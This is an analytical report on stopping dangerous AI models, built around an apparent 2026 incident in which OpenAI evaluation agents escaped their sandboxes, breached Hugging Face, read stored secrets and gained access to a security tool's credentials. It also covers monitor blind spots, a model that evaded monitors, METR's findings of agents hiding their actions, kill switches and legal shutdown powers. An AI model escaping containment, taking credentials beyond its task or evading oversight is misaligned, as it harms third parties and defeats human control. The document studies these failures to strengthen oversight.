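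From 8 to 19 July, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known there was anything to stop. The company had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but was not running them on these tests. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

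An OpenAI security tool finally raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself, and took control of a machine that the package service ran on. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its agents on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used models from the main model's family, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down.

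OpenAI accepts that it was too slow to respond, but its wording varies. In the technical report, it wrote that early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should" have, and admitted to weaknesses in how it escalated the warnings.

METR and Redwood had agreed to study the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. Their work therefore can't settle whether the advice of 27 June was reasonable, or who should have questioned the restart on 7 July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident. That may overstate the problem, but for preventing a repeat, the decisions of OpenAI's staff matter at least as much as the agents' conduct.

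### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now runs monitors that examine agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors flag something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

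The new rule's main benefit is that responders need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. If they don't yet understand what is happening, they must pause the test. The June responders had already confirmed that the warning was real, so the rule would have required them to pause if the alert counted as severe. But a monitor might have given it a lower grade, because scanning a network is less dramatic than escaping from a sandbox.

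The rule still depends on people responding to alerts. In August, OpenAI said it was working on infrastructure to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responded within a short time, and that its end goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It told members of Congress much the same, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). OpenAI also promised to clarify who can pause or terminate activity, isolate systems and approve restoration, and it's striking that a company with its resources still had to do so after the incident.

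OpenAI had some of its shutdown mechanisms in place by November. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes automatic stops when a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that monitoring now covers all internal uses involving tools. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, announced on 9 November as a way to track and stop AI workloads. This is probably the company-wide stopping tool that OpenAI said in August it was developing.

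### Adding up the delay

The time from the start of dangerous activity to its end is a sum:

total delay = detection time + paging time + decision time + execution time

Detection ends when a monitor flags the problem or an employee notices it. Paging ends when someone who can order a stop learns of the problem. The decision stage ends when that person gives the order, and execution ends when the model stops running.

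Counting from 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, the alert took 275 hours and 57 minutes to arrive, at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 that day, so paging, decision and execution together took at least 5 hours and 34 minutes. OpenAI's timeline doesn't separate the three steps. The table compares this with a response that uses the full 30 minutes each for paging and the decision, and 35 seconds for execution.

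| Case | Detection | Everything after detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 as it happened | 275 h 57 min | 5 h 34 min | 281 h 31 min |
| Same detection, new rules | 275 h 57 min | 1 h 1 min | 276 h 58 min |
| Detection within an hour, July's response | 1 h | 5 h 34 min | 6 h 34 min |
| Detection within an hour, new rules | 1 h | 1 h 1 min | 2 h 1 min |

With detection as slow as it was in July, the new rules would have cut the total delay by only 1.6%. They would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents had finished there six days before the alert. But under the rules, OpenAI's responders could have stopped the runs by about 13:04 on 19 July, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

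OpenAI's target for notifying staff doesn't limit detection time either, because it covers only the time after the monitors flag something. A monitor that misses an agent for eleven days and then pages someone within five minutes of flagging it would meet the target.

Better monitors alone, however, would have fixed only the July failure. In May, an internal team noticed the behaviour almost at once, but the warning didn't reach the right people. In June, the warning reached the responders, but the decision was wrong.

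OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The first Hugging Face secrets leaked at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have come no later than 04:38 on 10 July, at most 52.5 hours after the agents got online. Even if paging and deciding had taken an hour, responders could have stopped the runs before the breach.

This is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test of the monitors, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at catching this kind of behaviour. The next incident may look different. Astra was also later found to be able to evade monitors sometimes when told to, which is a reason to expect some misses.

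Even an hour can be too long. At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent made the upload that opened the breach. The upload worked three minutes later, and by 05:04 agents were sharing live Hugging Face credentials. If a monitor had caught the upload and responders had been paged at 04:35, responders who used their full 30 minutes would have given the order to halt at 05:05.

### A person, a committee or a machine

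Of these, only a machine could reliably have acted within those three minutes. The main argument against letting it act alone is the risk of false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 Heron sessions a day, one of which is dangerous. It catches the dangerous one 99% of the time and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. It would then raise about 100 false alarms a day, and each alert would have only about a 1% chance of being real.

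If an automated monitor stops every session it flags, it ends about 100 harmless sessions for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile when a lost session costs a few dollars and a real escape could cost millions, but it's harder to accept when a stop interrupts a training run on thousands of chips. If people check the alerts instead, at half an hour each, they need about 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for six or seven employees. After a few weeks of false alarms, those employees would probably stop expecting a real one.

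Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* that its monitors might pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks. It plans to tune the monitors so that they interrupt less. Tuning can make a monitor more accurate or just raise the threshold for an alert, and a customer who sees fewer interruptions can't tell which has happened.

A human responder can weigh context that a monitor lacks, but may be asleep when an alert arrives. Suppose each of three responders answers a page 95% of the time, independently. If any one of them can order a stop, nobody is available for about one alert in 8,000. If all three have to agree, at least one is missing for about 14% of alerts. A holiday or a network outage can make all three unavailable at once, so the real difference would be smaller, but it still favours letting one person stop a run.

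OpenAI's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether one team can end the experiments alone. The company pages three teams and expects "those teams" to pause, which could mean that they must agree. But it also writes that paged responders have the option to end the experiments, which suggests that one is enough. If all three must agree, the research team could block a pause, and it may be the team with a deadline for the results.

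Fear of blame also pushes a lone responder towards waiting. Halting an expensive run over a false alarm is a visible mistake that same day, whereas letting a run continue is usually right, and when it is wrong the damage may surface weeks later in another team's logs. Nobody has published the June responders' reasons, so it would be unfair to say that fear of blame influenced them. Still, a fixed rule helps people in their position because they can cite it to justify pausing a run after 30 minutes.

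Committee members share the blame for a decision, which may make them braver or just less attentive. A committee also needs time to meet. On 11 July, the agents went from the first upload to shared credentials in 29 minutes, and a committee might have needed that long to schedule a call.

An automatic stop can act at any hour, and fear of blame does not delay it, but the managers who set its thresholds feel the same pressures as everyone else. A capable agent might also attack it. The agents that read the security tool's credentials on 19 July had at least the beginnings of a way to interfere with the tool. An automatic stop therefore has to run somewhere that the agents it monitors cannot reach.

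Automated controls should halt the system in the few cases that are both severe and unambiguous, such as when a model in training reaches the internet. In all other cases, any single responder should be able to halt it. A group should approve the restart, because a slow decision does little harm while the system is off.

### Approving a restart

OpenAI had handled one restart fairly well before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them to a public website. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other people had already copied the method. After this and other incidents, the company paused internal access to the model.

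Staff then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking one action at a time. Before restoring limited access, they replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. By 20 July, the model had been back in use for several weeks without any serious problem that OpenAI knew of.

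The dates suggest that part of OpenAI had learned by around late June that a persistent model will look for weaknesses in its sandbox. The responders needed to know this on 27 June and again before the restart on 7 July.

In this system, the monitor pauses a session and the user can resume it after reviewing it. Customers using Astra in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may also get to review a paused action before continuing, while tasks sent directly from other software simply stop. Letting the user approve a restart is sensible for small alarms, but someone else should decide after a severe alarm because the user is the person who most wants the work finished.

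After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused much more than one model. The table combines the company's announcements of 18 August and 1 September.

| What OpenAI paused | For how long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly"; the rest came back case by case | A safer route for running code, then a check of each workload |
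| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, and smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August; a significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August | A move to the stricter environment, with safety work going first |
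| Some smaller experimental runs | Still paused on 1 September | Not stated |

Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, so the halt was never complete. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach and was paused because of its possible Critical rating.

OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It paid for the extra monitoring and moved staff to security and alignment work. TechSpot noted that the company never said when the slowdown began or when normal pace would return, which makes the full expense and delay hard to estimate from outside.

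OpenAI was much more careful with the August restarts than with the one in July, when it patched the package service and launched tens of thousands of agents soon afterwards. In August, it worked on the agents' behaviour as well as the holes they had used, and ran smaller experiments before the big one. But it also wrote its own restart conditions and judged whether it had met them, as it did when it released Astra. OpenAI didn't name who approved the 28 August restart in its announcement. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on the emergency controls. That committee may be able to block a restart under its contractual right to approve safety and security actions, but the briefings don't show that it approved this one.

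A restart condition is also only as reliable as the test used to check it. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its new containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. If they found any of these after 28 August, the large run had restarted in containment that still had flaws. It is sensible to restart a run only after such attacks stop succeeding.

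### What other developers disclose

Other companies' agents have also escaped, as OpenAI's did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Meta has reported similar behaviour in internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In May, before any of this became public, METR published a study of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some involving sandbox escapes and attempts to hide what they had done.

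That summer, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. Much depends on whether those safeguards are followed. OpenAI had monitors that would probably have caught its agents in July, but they weren't running on the tests that mattered.

Companies' written policies contain little detail on how quickly a system should be halted. METR tracks nine common elements of these policies, and none is a time limit for deciding or a rule about who approves a restart. Unusually, OpenAI has published clock times for its own failure, though it did so after a very public breach.

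The incident prompted several bills in Congress. One would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Members also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. Both companies replied, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called their answers inadequate and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs members had requested. Those logs might show what the June responders saw before they advised letting the test run.

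## What has to be switched off

OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds because it runs the model itself and knows where it is running. A model sold to customers runs in many places at once, and its agents may have started tasks that continue without it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a company can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many of them, so there is "no single plug to pull".

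According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a simple off-switch works only if people can spot the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A model confined to one company's test servers may well meet these conditions. Heron probably doesn't, because it now has customers, cloud partners and agents with passwords.

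### The parts of a running model

| What may have to stop | Who controls it | What continues if only this stops |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on the developer's servers | The developer, or the company that rents it the servers | Copies elsewhere, and any ordinary programs that Heron's agents have installed |
| Customer access | The developer and any partner that resells Heron | Heron's work for the developer's own staff, in tests and in training |
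| Agents already at work | Whoever launched them, often a customer | New agents can start, and the old agents' passwords still work |
| The credentials agents hold | The owner of each system the credentials open | The agents, though they can't enter those systems |
| Training runs | The developer's research staff | The released version of Heron |
| Copies at cloud partners | The cloud company | The developer's own service |
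| Models derived from Heron | Whoever made them | Heron itself, and any derived models missing from the list |

A shutdown also has to cover credentials, which are easy to forget. When OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in July, ending their runs did not make those secrets safe, because anyone with a copy could use them until their owners replaced them. Some commercial products now both stop an agent and block its credentials. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials. Axios quotes the company as saying that the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Presumably the switch can block only credentials the customer manages, not a password the agent has picked up elsewhere.

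A developer may have no control over the copies of its model that cloud partners hold. Amazon, for example, sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in accounts that Amazon staff run and the developer can't enter. This sensibly keeps customers' prompts private from the developer, but it also means that Heron's developer would have to ask Amazon to stop the model.

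Derived models include versions of Heron that customers have trained further on their own data, and smaller models trained on Heron's answers. Both can inherit Heron's faults while going by a different name. When OpenAI shut down a family of models in July, it at first missed one of its own derived models.

### From one account to every server

Most problems don't require stopping everything. O'Brien and colleagues describe measures ranging from blocking individual users to destroying the model. The table lists five of them from least to most disruptive.

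| Measure | Enough when | Not enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | One identifiable customer is misusing Heron | The customer can open another account, or many others can do the same thing |
| Slow the service | The harm depends on volume, as with mass disinformation | A single answer could be disastrous |
| Disable a capability | The danger is confined to one kind of task or tool | Users keep finding ways around the block |
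| Return to an earlier model | The fault came with the new version | The earlier model has it too |
| Stop all inference | Nobody can tell which uses are safe, or Heron itself is acting dangerously | Copies are running elsewhere |

A developer can combine these, for instance by slowing Heron for everyone except hospitals and emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario where exempting some customers would fail. Attackers use a leaked model to break through another company's safeguards, and that company withdraws its model even from trusted customers because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

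Narrow measures depend on finding the right target. Axios reports that when Anthropic's monitor was tested on 40 simulated attacks, it missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. If Heron's monitor were that unreliable, suspending the agents it flagged would leave many others running.

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all users in June 2026 because it had not prepared a way to cut off only foreign nationals. Returning to an earlier model would not have solved the problem that worried the government. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. Anthropic eventually satisfied the government by disabling a capability. It trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes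 blocked requests to Opus 4.8, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. The filter was not an option on the evening of 12 June because it did not yet exist.

Beyond stopping all inference, the developer can cut the power or delete every copy of the weights. Deletion is rarely a sensible first move, since investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong.

### A hospital that depends on Heron

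Suppose a hospital uses Heron to sort 2,000 patient messages a day by urgency, draft discharge letters, and order supplies as an agent. After the Fable withdrawal, Gartner's *First Takes* advised businesses to rank the affected processes by how critical, autonomous, reversible and dependent on the model they were. By that ranking, sorting the messages is the most urgent problem. Someone should also check the supply agent's unfinished orders early, because it was acting by itself. The letters can wait, since doctors can write their own.

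A nurse can sort perhaps 30 messages an hour, so replacing Heron, which handles 2,000 messages a day, would take about 67 hours of nursing time a day. If the hospital can spare only 24 hours, nurses will sort 720 messages and leave 1,280 unread on the first day. If 1% of messages are urgent, about 13 of the unread ones will be urgent.

Now suppose the hospital has kept a simpler program that can reliably sort 80% of messages. That leaves 400 for the nurses, who can sort them in about 13 hours, and nobody waits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which specialised systems take over tasks such as driving after a shutdown.

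Even a few hours' notice would let the hospital call in more nurses and close its open orders. A bank needs notice more, because its agent may have taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in a set order. But notice also gives a dangerous agent, or a criminal using it, more time to act. A bank therefore needs software that can complete or cancel half-finished payments without Heron, in case the halt comes without warning.

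The hospital can test its fallback by switching Heron off on a quiet morning every few months. It may discover that the backup program needs a password only Heron's agent has, or that the backup is a model derived from Heron. Hospitals and banks could also ask for their own switch. Some companies already want their contracts to give them the power to halt a vendor's AI, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

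This preparation also affects whether anyone orders a halt. Suppose Heron might cause $2 billion of damage, and a day's halt would cost its customers $200 million if they have no fallbacks and $20 million if they do. A decision-maker who gives both kinds of loss equal weight would halt Heron when the chance of damage was above 10% if customers had no fallbacks, or above 1% if they did. At a 5% chance, the decision-maker would order a halt only if customers had fallbacks, such as old software that hospitals had kept.

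O'Brien and colleagues expected this problem to grow as more customers used AI models for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many people depended on either. Fable was also three days old when it was withdrawn. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that the withdrawal probably did businesses little harm because most had not yet built anything important on Fable, and warned that the next suspension might not come so early. The Fable case is therefore weak evidence of whether a government or a company would switch off a model that thousands of hospitals had used for a year.

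### Copies the developer can't reach

Sometimes a customer wants a model that its developer can't switch off. In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no "kill switch" for them and couldn't see what they were doing, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) specifies that this concerned classified military networks. Anthropic had a motive to say so, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and the company wanted to show that it couldn't interfere. The claim is still believable, since a military that feared sabotage would be unlikely to leave a vendor with remote access. The Pentagon can presumably turn the models off itself, though it understands them less well than Anthropic does.

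Once a model's weights are published, thousands of people may be running copies, and each copy would have to be shut down separately. O'Brien and colleagues call their measures "largely unenforceable" for such models. Cloud companies could help, because many people who want to run a very large model have to rent the hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that these companies already routinely suspend customers' accounts. But a determined customer can move to a provider in another country, and a suspension doesn't affect anyone who owns enough chips to run the model.

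Thieves who stole Heron's weights would also hide them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that hidden marks in a model's output, or tools that recognise AI-written text, might help investigators locate a rogue system. Shutting it down is then fairly simple if it is still confined to data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers cutting a data centre's main and backup power, but warns that this could also shut down other services in the building, which could include the hospital's patient records. It's safer to keep AI chips separate from everything else, or to unplug only the servers running the AI.

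### Chips that need a licence

Investigators can't unplug machines they haven't found, and a thief can block any stop signal sent over the internet. Some researchers therefore want chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their licence to run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it. The licence gives a running system the same default as a release gate, which is to stop if nobody responds.

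The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, who would scatter thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each chip. They work as follows:

1. A block generates a random number and sends it, through the chip's owner, to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance.
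4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as routing data.

An old licence cannot be reused because the random number changes every time. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To run a stolen chip without a valid licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

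This would be a slow switch, though. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't disable honest users' chips. If licences lasted three days and the authority stopped renewing all of them, chips with evenly spread renewal dates would run for another day and a half on average. Each licence also allows a set number of operations, not hours, so an owner could make it last twice as long by running the chip at half speed. Such a delay may be acceptable when the target is a stolen copy of Heron in a hidden data centre, but the switch would not interrupt an agent in the middle of an attack. The authority would also need to know which chips were running Heron, or else stop everyone's.

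Nobody appears to make such a chip yet. Ansari considers the idea plausible but says there is no working prototype, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide adoption another four years. If a chip company had started in April 2026, when Ansari's survey appeared, licensed chips would become common between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips would keep working without a licence.

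Parts of the technology already exist. The H100 can verify its own firmware and prove this to an outsider, and Intel has sold chips with features that customers pay to unlock. The US Congress is considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could do these checks, although the industry's association had called them "potentially infeasible". Knowing a chip's location would help investigators find a stolen model but would not stop the model from running.

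Licensing would also create new targets. Anyone who stole the authority's secret key could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of it would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes backups, secure storage and separate keys for different batches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about chip security in general. It notes that most makers of high-performance chips don't seem to have leading outside experts attack their designs, and that a flaw found later could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

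The harder objection is that whoever controls the licences could switch off a rival company's AI, or a whole country's, for reasons unrelated to safety. Ansari expects many states to refuse for this reason. Splitting the key among several governments helps, but vetoing a licence renewal causes a shutdown instead of blocking one. If all five members of a group must sign each renewal, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing, whereas if three signatures are enough, a shutdown takes three refusals.

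A narrower licence would be less open to abuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes licensing in a proposed "Compute Pause Button", which would temporarily halt only training runs above a set size. The hospital's copy of Heron would keep running, but so would a thief's copy if the thief only wanted to use it.

### What a drill would measure

A company can test how much of this works by switching Heron off in a drill. A useful drill would produce at least four numbers, and the Fable withdrawal gives a rough idea of some of them.

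| Measure | How to score it | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the order to the last copy's last output | About 4 h 40 min for users to lose access |
| Share of copies reached | Copies stopped, divided by all copies running | Not published |
| Services harmed | Critical tasks that failed, and for how long | Probably few |
| Time to safe restart | From the stop until the model passes agreed tests and customers have it back | Nearly 19 days, and longer on cloud platforms |

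The first figure measures the time from the arrival of the government's letter to users losing access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the letter's arrival at 5:21 p.m., and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) puts the loss of access at about 10 p.m. The figure probably overstates how long the shutdown itself took, because Anthropic was also arguing with officials after learning of the order. The restart figure includes two weeks of negotiation and the training of the new filter. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Anthropic's direct users then regained access to Fable, followed soon afterwards by customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

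The share of copies reached is the hardest to measure accurately, because a company that has lost track of a copy will also leave it out of the total. To check for this, the organisers could start ten harmless copies beforehand without telling the responders, including one under another name and one at a cloud partner. If responders stopped every listed copy but only six of the hidden ones, the company would know that the problem was its list. Stopping every copy matters more than stopping a high share of them, since one surviving agent with valid credentials may be able to start others.

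No frontier developer is known to have published a drill of this kind, including OpenAI, whose 2023 rules called for yearly safety drills. This is only weak evidence that nobody has run one. A developer has some reason to keep the details private, because a list of the copies it failed to reach would help a thief. It could publish the four numbers without the list, and hospitals and banks could use them to decide how much fallback they need.

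## Government powers to delay, restrict or shut down a model

President Donald Trump signed an order on frontier models that left developers free to choose whether to cooperate. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline. That June, officials asked one company to cooperate voluntarily and compelled another under a law that Congress had written for other purposes. Two bills now before Congress would create a specific power to stop a dangerous model. The European Commission has had such a power since August.

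### A review without a veto

On 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review for developers. Heron's developer would first ask whether Heron counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. If Heron qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

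Officials can use the 30 days to find problems and warn the company, but the order doesn't let them forbid the release or extend the review. Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, partly because its review period was longer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

A developer can't easily tell in advance which models qualify. The order doesn't define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and the tests are secret. The tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. The Service adds that the review could miss dangers if a major developer declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short.

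One clause states that the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. This protects developers less than it seems to, because the clause does not limit the government's powers under any other law, and Commerce used one of those laws ten days later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might also use the review to impose "soft mandates", requirements that are officially voluntary but compulsory in practice.

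### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first, with officials "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy.

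Neither office regulates companies, and Altman described a request, so OpenAI could probably have refused without breaking any law. But Fable had been offline for twelve days when Altman spoke, and anyone at OpenAI could see what Commerce might do to a company that refused. OpenAI may also have agreed that caution was sensible. The trouble with a soft mandate is that outsiders can't tell whether a company complied because it feared the consequences of refusing or because it agreed.

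The government had asked for the right to approve customers, so each one stayed out of the preview until an official agreed. The offices don't appear to have published criteria for choosing customers or for ending the preview. A hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 and didn't get it would have had no ruling to appeal, because legally no one had refused it access.

The preview can't have mattered for long, because OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, ten weeks after Altman told staff about the request.

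### The law behind the Fable order

The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, was binding. Associated Press (2026) called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. According to Reuters (2026), which saw a copy of the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

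The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce inform a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

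It's less clear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but customers never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff, including some who might be needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers.** Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might count. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work.
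- **Access to the running model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software on American servers. The House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short.

Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible, but no court appears to have ruled on it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export law as unprecedented. Anthropic had its models back by 1 July.

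The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the safeguard bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. There was no published standard for how dangerous a model had to be, so neither account could settle whether the order was justified. Anthropic learned through negotiation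 what would end the suspension.

### Two bills with written triggers

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would write a trigger for government intervention into law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with shutdown. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would regulate frontier models generally, and its Section 8 would create emergency orders.

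| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce secretary, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already happened | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Harm needed | None for some incidents; for others, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
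| Companies | Those that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year | Any that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What an order can stop | Inference and customer access; training isn't listed | Development, internal use and release |
| Duration | No limit stated | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable orders of up to 90 days |
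| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days | A hearing at Commerce first; a federal court only after a final order |
| Verification | Audit, remote data or inspection | No check on compliance with the order specified |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |

The Kill Switch Act would first ensure that companies could obey orders. Within 90 days of enactment, Homeland Security would have to require them to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. The bill's measures closely resemble those O'Brien and colleagues set out in 2023, and it uses their phrase,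 "deployment corrections".

The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for a restart. A company can ask the secretary to reconsider, but only in the first 48 hours, and the petition fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. If Heron's developer found and repaired the fault in week three, it would have no procedure under the bill for asking to switch Heron back on.

An order to stop inference may also stop more than the drafters intended. In reinforcement learning, a model must run to produce the attempts it learns from, so stopping all of Heron's inference would halt that part of its training too, though not pre-training. The secretary's orders "may include" the listed actions, which leaves some room to argue that other actions are allowed.

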